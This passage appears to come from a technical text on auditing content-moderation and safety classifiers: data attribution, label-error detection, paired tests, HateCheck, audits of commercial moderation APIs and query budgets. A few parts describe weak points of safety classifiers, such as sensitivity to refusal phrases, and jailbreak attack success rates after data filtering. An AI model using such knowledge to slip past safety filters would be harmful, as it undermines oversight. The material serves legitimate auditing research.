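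A fifth of the supposedly non-toxic training posts were insults, which made the insults easier to find than in most real datasets. If only 1% were insults, a ranking that found them at several times the random rate would still return mostly harmless posts.

In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) later applied the simplest of these methods, embedding similarity, to four hate speech datasets. They wrote 500 test posts with the help of GPT-4o, found the ones a classifier got wrong, and deleted the most similar training posts that carried the label it had wrongly predicted. They repeated this until they judged the results to be at their best.

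Deleting 8,343 of the 16,907 posts in the Twitter dataset with the football problem raised recall on one collection of implicit hate speech from 0.06 to 0.64, but raised F1 only from 0.51 to 0.59. On an ordinary hate speech dataset, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.76. When the classifier misses hate speech, this procedure deletes training posts labelled harmless, so it probably made the classifier more likely to flag any post. Deleting the same number of harmless posts at random would have shown how much of the gain came from which posts were chosen.

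### Unsafe examples and safe look-alikes

Researchers also use attribution to search a chatbot's training data for the examples that make it unsafe. For this task, they can compare attribution with content classifiers that label each example from its text alone.

Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and gave each attribution method other unsafe conversations as a reference. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores below summarise precision across all levels of recall, and 1 is perfect. The attribution methods used a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

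| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar embeddings | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS (similar gradients) | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (content classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard (content classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The look-alikes hardly affected the content classifiers, but the attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe answers. Ranking refusals among the causes of unsafe answers is a mistake because refusals should make a chatbot safer. This is true even though attribution is meant to find influential examples, which need not have unsafe content.

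Attribution did better in a study by Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They noticed that most words in a long unsafe answer are harmless and add noise to its gradient. So they used Llama Guard and human reviewers to pick a few clearly unsafe training examples, then searched for others with similar gradients. On the same precision measure, their method scored 0.52 on one dataset, where WildGuard scored 0.45, and 0.74 on another, where WildGuard scored 0.86.

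The researchers also retrained two models after removing the 100 examples each method ranked highest. Llama 3 then gave unsafe answers to 87% of the first dataset's 30 test prompts with their method and 90% with WildGuard, a difference of one prompt. For Gemma 2, the gap was four prompts. They describe their method as significantly better than the alternatives, but the test is too small to establish that.

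The case for attribution is stronger where no content classifier covers the problem. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations. Their attribution method found 67 of them in its top 100, while a search using general-purpose embeddings found 50.

### Finding wrong labels

An example with a wrong label often has a large *self-influence*, which is its influence on the model's answer to that example. Other examples support the correct label, so the model learns the wrong one mainly from the mislabeled example itself. An auditor can rank the training set by self-influence and check the labels, starting with the highest.

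Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of small photographs and tested how well TracIn could find them. Checking the first 20% of TracIn's ranking uncovered more than 80% of the errors, while influence functions, restricted to the network's last layer to save computation, uncovered less than half. The gap depends on the task. On handwritten digits, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found over 80% of the errors in the first 20% with a measure that influence functions closely approximate. On digits with a fifth of the labels wrong, *f-INE* and TracIn performed almost identically, slightly ahead of influence functions and well ahead of TRAK.

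Self-influence becomes less useful once a model has memorised its wrong labels. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, and so are their gradients. In November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, described a test that still works at that stage. It ignores the size of an example's gradient and looks at how the gradient is spread across the model's weights:

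qᵢ(y) = |gᵢ(y)| / Σ|gᵢ(y)|

Here gᵢ(y) is the gradient on example i if its label were y, and the sum runs over the weights in a few chosen layers. Memorising a label multiplies the whole gradient by a small number, which the division cancels. The method then compares each example's pattern with μ_c, the average pattern of the examples labelled c:

mᵢ(y) = cos(qᵢ(y), μ_y) − max over c ≠ y of cos(qᵢ(y), μ_c)

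The cosine measures how similar two patterns are. Let a be the other category that example i most resembles. The method recomputes the pattern with a as the label and reports a labelling error if mᵢ(a) is greater than mᵢ(y). For instance, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" fits neither category's usual pattern, but it fits the "cat" pattern well once its label is changed to "cat".

In 22 tests on images, this method had an average AUC of 0.95 for separating wrong labels from right ones, compared with 0.83 for self-influence in the final model. TracIn scored 0.94, which was not a statistically significant difference from 0.95, but it needs checkpoints from training, which an outside auditor may not have.

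Li and colleagues also compared their method with *confident learning*, which looks for labels that a model's predictions contradict. To keep a model from simply repeating labels it has memorised, confident learning trains extra models and has each one predict only examples it has not seen. The averages below cover 11 of the image tests:

| | Label-swap method | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
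| AUC | 0.958 | 0.969 |
| Share of reported errors that are real | 94% | 85% |
| Number reported, relative to the true number of errors | 74% | 93% |
| Extra models to train | none | 4 |
| Time | 14 seconds | about 23 minutes |

Confident learning estimated the number of wrong labels more accurately, while the label-swap method wrongly flagged fewer correct labels. Retraining without the examples each method flagged gave almost the same accuracy, 90.2% for label-swap and 90.3% for confident learning.

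The results on text were much weaker. Across nine tests, the label-swap method had an average AUC of 0.72 and TracIn 0.76. None of the texts came from content moderation. The label-swap method also tends to miss errors between similar categories. On one image set, it found 54% of the errors between broad groups but only 28% of those within a group. In moderation, it would probably miss some errors such as a news report labelled as a drug advertisement.

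A consistent bias would be even harder to find because the average patterns come from the same labels that are being checked. If annotators had labeled most harmless tweets in a dialect as abusive, those tweets would help define the usual pattern for "abusive". When annotators disagree because their values differ, no method can determine which label is wrong.

The label-swap method could still help auditors when a company won't let them see its data. The company can run the calculation itself and give the auditor a few numbers per example, eight for a classifier with two categories. Li and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct images from these numbers, and the results were no closer to the originals than an average image of the category. They did not try to reconstruct text. The auditor also has to trust the company to do the calculation honestly.

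### Explaining one strange decision

An auditor may want to find the few training examples that led a drugs classifier to flag a codeine leaflet. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) shows how much the results of such a search can vary in quality. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some training images, then traced individual mistakes back to the training data. For a misread digit, all ten of the training images ranked most harmful had wrong labels, but for a misread chest X-ray only three of the ten did. Some of the others contained odd patterns or artefacts, which may have contributed to the mistake, or the method may have ranked those images highly by accident.

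*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) gives one reason for such noise. In deep networks, an example tends to have a clear influence on examples that truly belong to its class, but a small and erratic influence on those in other classes. The auditor can therefore hope to find other leaflets that annotators wrongly labelled as advertisements, but a ranking of the real advertisements that contributed to the decision would be less reliable.

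Retraining can check the result, and it is practical once attribution has narrowed the search. If the top of the list includes six mislabelled leaflets, the auditor can correct their labels and train ten classifiers with different random seeds, then train ten more without the corrections. If one of the first ten flags the leaflet in question and nine of the second ten do, the six labels very probably caused the decision.

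### Removing a group

Many questions about training data concern groups of examples, such as all the posts from one website or all those labeled by one annotator. Adding up the estimated effects of single examples can give the wrong answer for a group. In the drugs data, deleting the recipe raises a recipe's score by 2, and deleting the news report leaves that score unchanged. These effects add up to 2, but deleting both examples raises the score by only 1, from −1 to 0.

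Duplicates cause a more serious error. If the training set contained two copies of the recipe, deleting either one would change nothing, because the other would keep the boundary where it is. Leave-one-out would therefore give each copy an influence of zero, even though deleting both would make the classifier flag recipes. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage of TracIn, which assigns influence to each copy for its part in training.

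For large models, the evidence on removing groups of training examples is mixed. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to rank the training text of a small language model by its contribution to toxic output. Removing up to 10% of the text and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents ranked highly because of common words and punctuation.

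The researchers then subtracted each passage's influence on harmless output, scored single words instead of whole documents, and trained the model to avoid the worst-scoring words. The resulting model was up to ten times less toxic than one trained in the ordinary way. Better attribution accounts for only part of the improvement, because they also replaced deletion with a penalty. Scoring a billion words or word fragments with a model of 1 billion weights took 145 hours on one high-end processor, though a smaller model and some shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours.

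Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made the calculation much cheaper by leaving out the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of a small language model. With eight processors, they handled 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three models on the rest and attacked them with an automated jailbreak method:

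| Training data | Qwen | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Without the 20% a language model judged least safe | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Without the 20% that gradients selected | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The figures are attack success rates. The gradient method also outperformed random removal and an earlier gradient method. Most of the removed examples looked harmless. They included arithmetic word problems and calculations that ended in a programming error, which a content classifier would have no reason to flag. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these features cause unsafe behaviour. Testing that would require removing only such examples and retraining.

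A ranking of training examples made with one model may not suit another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that when training on narrow bad advice makes models broadly harmful, the most damaging examples differ from model to model. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that some harmful examples do more damage than others, and checked its rankings by retraining. But Reddy and colleagues used one small Qwen model to choose examples for all three models in their test, so a ranking can transfer well enough to be used for removing a large group of examples, even if the order of individual examples changes.

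A large group of training examples can influence a classifier even when no single example has much effect. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data of WildGuard, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". Safety classifiers trained on this and a similar dataset were unusually sensitive to refusal phrases, which suggests that they had learned to treat such phrases as a sign of safety. Deleting any one refusal would have almost no effect, so leave-one-out would miss the pattern. An auditor could find it by counting the labels for each type of response.

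## How can an auditor test what the trained classifier treats as sensitive?

Reading the training data or tracing decisions back to it gives an auditor a guess about what the classifier flags. To test the guess, the auditor can write two versions of a text that differ only in the suspected feature, submit both to the trained classifier, and compare its decisions. This is more informative than submitting random posts, which differ from one another in many ways at once.

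### Pairs that differ in one feature

In the invented drugs dataset, the word "gram" was a strong marker of flagged posts. An auditor might suspect that the classifier treats it as evidence of drug dealing even in harmless texts. To find out, the auditor writes 200 harmless sentences about cooking and jewellery in two versions, one with "gram" and one with another measure, such as "Add one gram of saffron" and "Add one pinch of saffron". The policy permits both versions, so the decisions should match. Suppose these are the results:

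| | Other measure: flagged | Other measure: not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Gram": flagged | 6 | 31 |
| "Gram": not flagged | 4 | 159 |

The classifier flags 37 of the "gram" versions (18.5%) and 10 of the others (5%). McNemar's test uses only the 35 pairs in which the two decisions differ. The classifier flags only the "gram" version in 31 of these pairs and only the other version in 4. If the choice of word had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 290,000 tests. The auditor can conclude that "gram" makes the classifier more likely to flag these sentences, but can't tell how many real users this affects without knowing how often they write such sentences.

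The auditor should also try several replacements, because a word and its replacement may differ in more than one respect. "Pinch", for instance, is more informal than "gram".

Some services also give different answers to the same text. *Digital Guardians* (2025) ran 1,592 German newspaper comments through OpenAI's moderation service three times, and the counts of correct and incorrect decisions shifted by one or two. That shift is far too small to explain a result like the one above, but it could matter when only a few pairs differ. An auditor can submit each text several times to measure how much of the difference is noise.

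Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call a pair *responsive* if changing the feature changes the decision. If a share ε of all possible pairs is responsive, the chance that n random pairs include none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs roughly

n = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

pairs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300. An auditor who tries 300 random pairs without seeing a change can therefore be 95% confident that the feature matters in no more than about 1% of such pairs.

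### HateCheck and functional test suites

A functional test suite tests many suspicions about a classifier at once, using a separate set of short texts for each. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built an influential one for hate speech, *HateCheck*. They drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate to list 59 abilities a classifier might need. They kept 29, leaving out disputed ones such as judging humour.

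Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, including threats, slurs, dehumanising descriptions and disguised spellings. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as reclaimed slurs, insults aimed at objects, and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The researchers wrote each harmless text as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. Five annotators checked every text. The researchers then removed ambiguous texts and any others built from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

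They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. They had fine-tuned one version on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000, from the same two collections in which Sap and colleagues had found a link between dialect and labels. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on some of the tests:

| Test | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
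|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats (hateful) | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Slurs used as insults (hateful) | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mentions of a group (harmless) | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it (harmless) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

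Perspective caught every direct threat but flagged nearly all the sentences that negated a hateful statement, so it was probably responding to the hateful words regardless of the negation. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless texts are misleading because it flagged very little of anything, including only 9% of the hateful texts in the whole suite. An auditor therefore has to read the scores on hateful texts and their harmless contrasts together.

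The two BERT models show how much the training data can matter. Their F1 scores on held-out tweets were almost the same, 0.71 and 0.70, but the model trained on the smaller collection classified only 35% of the test texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The other model did worst on texts about disabled people, classifying 37% correctly. The models had the same design, and Röttger and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, though the random seed could explain part of it.

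Passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one specific weakness. Auditors also need to adapt a test suite to its setting. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages but dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. For the drugs classifier, an auditor could write one test for each clause of the policy, including one for requests for help with addiction, which the training data lacked.

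### Audits of commercial moderation services

Later audits applied these methods to services that companies sell to websites. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. They first measured error rates on existing datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, including ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit hate, and Civil Comments, which contains more explicit hate.

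| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

(The table omits OpenAI because its published error rates on ToxiGen don't match its published accuracy.)

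Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, yet its AUC was 0.83, so it usually gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no decisions might have concluded that Perspective could not detect implicit hate at all.

The researchers then built 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences that differed only in an identity term, such as "gay" in place of "straight". Terms for most minorities raised the scores, with "gay" raising them by an average of 0.24. The effect was larger in harmless sentences, because hateful ones already scored close to the maximum.

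These pairs also helped correct a guess based on error rates. Google's service wrongly flagged so many harmless texts that the researchers expected Muslim identity terms to have a strong effect, but the pairs did not show one. The researchers suggest that other words common in the same texts, such as "Islam", might have caused the errors. A high error rate on texts about a group can have several causes, and a paired test can check them one at a time.

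In a third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. They used SHAP, which masks words in many combinations and averages how much the score changes when a given word is present. "Gay" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen, and "lucky" and "health" were among those that contributed most to its misses. The experiment took more than a million queries, even though it covered only misclassified texts. Because it left out correctly classified texts, it can't show whether the same words contribute to correct decisions more often than to wrong ones.

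Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the apparent errors and judged that each service had sometimes been right. They judged 2% to 13% of each service's false alarms to be hateful and 7% to 12% of its misses to be harmless.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. On hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for a moderation service from Mistral. Scores from different systems don't share a scale, so this gap may not be the inconsistency the researchers describe.

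One audit compared scores with yes-or-no decisions to infer thresholds that the companies had not documented, about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.63 for Mistral's. It also tested positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. Mistral's service scored these sentences above 0.99, while OpenAI's scores averaged 0.03. Mistral's service evidently reacts to the group's name, while OpenAI's gives more weight to what the sentence says about the group. Which service is wrong depends on whether the policy forbids praise for such groups.

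An auditor can also learn what a classifier covers by comparing it with a different kind of filter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared filters for training data with safety classifiers for chatbots, and examined the sentences that only the safety classifiers flagged. On these sentences, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property and privacy, while 23% of the flags from Qwen3Guard, built by the Chinese company Alibaba, were for "politically sensitive topics". The training-data filters were not designed to detect these subjects, so the difference partly reflects what each builder defined as unsafe.

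### A service that changes during the audit

An audit describes the version of a classifier that the auditor tested. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, which is due to close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective's models without publishing version numbers or a log of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the label changed from toxic to non-toxic for about 10,000 prompts and the other way for 232. This cut the number of prompts labeled toxic by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 language models in a benchmark that relied on the scores.

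The service also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Two texts that differed only after that point would have received identical scores, so an auditor might have wrongly concluded that the feature being tested had no effect.

The review also found that Perspective's public definition of toxicity is narrower than the one in its annotation instructions. The public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let annotators apply the label if *either* condition held. An auditor could find by querying Perspective that it flagged rude comments unlikely to drive anyone away, but would need the instructions to learn that the labels allowed this. Hartmann and colleagues likewise say that researchers could measure bias but could not trace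 its source without the data and details of the annotation.

### When the auditor has the data but not the model

An auditor who obtains a training set but can't query the classifier can train a substitute on the same data and test that instead. Earlier studies of dialect and of football tweets used essentially this method to find out what a classifier learns from a dataset.

One substitute is not enough because, as Gomez and colleagues found, changing only the random seed can reverse some decisions. The auditor should therefore train several with different seeds and, if the builders' choice is unknown, different pretrained models. Suppose ten substitutes for the drugs classifier give these results:

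| Text | Substitutes that flag it |
|---|---|
| Dealer's advertisement | 10 |
| Codeine leaflet | 9 |
| Request for help with addiction | 5 |
| News report on a dealer's trial | 0 |

Most classifiers trained on this data would probably flag the leaflet. The data doesn't determine whether a classifier flags the request for help, so the auditor can't predict what the real one does with it. With only one substitute, the auditor would have seen a definite yes or no and had no reason to doubt it.

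Agreement among the substitutes is limited evidence of how the real classifier behaves. Even if all ten let the news report through, about a quarter of all such training runs could still flag it (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). If all ten start from the same pretrained model, they may also agree because of something that model learned during pretraining. The auditor also has to guess the real classifier's threshold. A few known decisions by the real system, such as post removals, can help rule out substitutes that behave differently.

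### When the auditor has the model but not the data

Some classifiers return only a label, such as 0 or 1, without explaining what it means. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for working out a label's meaning from the labels alone.

The auditor first has a language model write sentences around words from WordNet, a database of English words arranged from general to specific. The auditor then runs the sentences through the classifier and groups them by label. This produces few sentences for rare labels such as "jailbreak", so the auditor adds related words, paraphrases and a collection of harmful sentences, which language models tend not to write.

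The next step measures how far each sentence can vary before its label changes. An encoder turns the sentence s into an embedding, software adds random noise of size α, and a decoder turns the result back into a sentence. The *sampling radius* is the largest α for which

P[M(Dec(Enc(s) + noise)) = M(s)] ≥ η

where M is the classifier, Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and η is a chosen share, for example 0.7. If at least 70% of the variants keep the label, the software tries more noise, and otherwise it tries less. It then selects sentences that have a large radius, lie close to the average for their own label, and lie far from the averages for other labels.

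Finally, a language model reads the selected sentences and proposes short descriptions of what they have in common. Another model checks how many of the sentences imply each description.

Du and colleagues tested the method on five classifiers, taking 100 new sentences from the region found for each label. On average, 92.24% of these sentences received the expected label. The descriptions were good for an emotion classifier, where the label "fear" was described as "fear, danger". They were much less useful for safety classifiers. The toxic label was described as "irrationality, harm". For the jailbreak label, 84% of the sentences received the expected label, but the description was "fulfillment, prerequisites", from which a reader would be unlikely to guess that the classifier detects jailbreaks.

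High consistency doesn't show that a description is right. The 92.24% measures whether the method can produce more sentences with the same label, and the description comes later and isn't part of that test. In the spam classifier, both labels had a consistency of at least 93%, yet the method described ordinary messages as "brightness, cleanliness". Consistency is also easy to achieve for a label that covers almost everything. If a classifier labels 99% of all sentences non-toxic, nearly any collection of sentences will be consistent.

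A sensible description of what a classifier flags can still be too narrow. Suppose a classifier flags instructions on every subject, but the sentences selected for its positive label are all about making drugs. Every variant of those sentences might keep the label, and "drug instructions" would describe them accurately, but the classifier would also flag a cake recipe. To test a description, the auditor has to write new texts that fit it and others that almost fit, then check whether the classifier flags only the ones that fit.

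The researchers also applied the method to an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical and those with label 1 mostly favourable, so they concluded that it detects positive and negative sentiment. That is plausible but unconfirmed. The similarity scores they offered as further evidence were also fairly close, with label 0 scoring 0.36 against "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier and 0.31 against ordinary messages in the spam classifier.

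### How many queries an audit needs

The number of queries an auditor needs depends on the question. Finding out whether a feature ever matters takes about 1/ε random pairs, as above. Measuring a rate, or the difference between the rates for two groups, takes more. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) gives a figure of roughly 1/ε² random queries for an error of at most ε. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 queries for an error of two percentage points and 10,000 for an error of one.

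If the classifier is simple, an auditor can use fewer queries by choosing them carefully. For a linear classifier with d features and normally distributed inputs, the same paper describes a method that needs about d queries, up to logarithmic factors. It searches along each feature for the point where the decision changes, and the auditor can calculate the relative sizes of the weights from these points. This helps when d is 20, but not when a classifier has thousands of features.

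Explanations from the company can further reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Yadav and colleagues consider a *counterfactual explanation*, the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. In the two-feature drugs example without the recipe, the weights were (0,2) and b was −1. The closest unflagged point to the drug instructions at (1,1) is (1, 0.5). The first feature, whether a post mentions drugs, is the same at both points, so the auditor can tell from a single explanation that it has no effect on this classifier. The proof applies to linear classifiers and assumes that the company answers truthfully.

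For language models, *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) combines queries with substitute models. The method estimates how much better a classifier ranks texts about one group than texts about another, measured as a difference in AUC. It starts with a few queries and trains two substitutes that closely reproduce the observed scores, one with the largest possible difference in AUC between the groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the texts on which the two substitutes' scores differ most, and repeats the process until their estimates of the AUC difference are close.

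On a hate speech classifier, this method took an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true difference, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. Getting within 0.05 took 80 queries, compared with 452. The researchers had deliberately made this classifier severely biased by reversing labels. With GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model whose bias they had not introduced, the figures for an error of 0.02 were 340 and 1,748.

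The method also needs a large collection of texts with known labels and groups, and it measures one specified difference instead of discovering what the classifier flags. The substitutes imitated the classifier reliably only after about 500 to 750 queries, but before that they were still useful for choosing the next query.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that an auditor comparing several groups needs a minimum number of queries, however well they are chosen, which depends on how complex the possible differences between the groups are. The queries also have to resemble the texts the system receives in use, or even a precise measurement will be of the wrong rate. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors with access to different populations pool their summary statistics, which covers more kinds of users and divides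 the work.

When a small audit finds no effect, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If a regulator presumes that a classifier complies, the company passes when 50 pairs show no change. If the company has to prove that a feature has almost no effect, 50 pairs are too few.

### Inferring the training data from the model

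An auditor who has a copy of the model can sometimes infer what its training data was like. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) built many training sets, some with a certain property and some without, and trained a classifier on each. They then trained a meta-classifier to recognise the property from these classifiers' parameters. The meta-classifier predicts whether a new model's training data had the property.

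The researchers used this method to detect the accent of the speakers whose recordings had trained a speech recogniser, and whether a certain kind of network traffic had appeared in another classifier's training data. An auditor could try the same with a drugs classifier by training some models with news reports as negative examples and some without. But the researchers used strongly biased training sets and simple yes-or-no properties, and their models were much smaller than modern language models. The auditor also needs to know the training method and have full access to the model. Even then, the method can detect only properties that someone has thought to test for.

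Some facts about the training data cannot be recovered from the trained model. Deleting the weather post from the four-example drugs data left the classifier unchanged, so an auditor cannot tell from queries or the weights whether the post was in the training set. Yadav and colleagues call a property *testable* by queries only if any two models that give the same output on every input must either both have the property or both lack it. An auditor can therefore use queries to test whether a classifier flags codeine leaflets, but not to find out who labelled them.

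### Which access answers which question

| The auditor has | Questions this can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How did annotators treat each kind of text? With several substitutes, which decisions does the data largely determine? | What does the deployed classifier do, and at what threshold? |
| Queries to the model | Does the classifier flag this text? Does changing one feature change the decision? | Did the labels, the mix of examples or the pretrained model cause the result? |
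| Training data and queries | Does the classifier follow its labels? Does a pattern in the data affect its decisions? | Which examples caused a particular decision? |
| Training data, queries and the means to retrain | Does changing certain examples or labels change the decision? | Why did the builders choose those examples? |
| The model's weights, without the data | Did the training data have a certain broad property? | Which examples did it contain, and who labelled them? |

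An auditor can query the drugs classifier to see whether it flags a codeine leaflet. If it does, the auditor can check how annotators labelled similar leaflets in the training data. The classifier followed its labels if those leaflets were marked positive and departed from them if they were marked negative. Neither the query nor the training data shows whether the builders wanted leaflets flagged. Cen and Alur note that testing a model can't reveal its developers' intentions, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as annotation instructions or internal messages.
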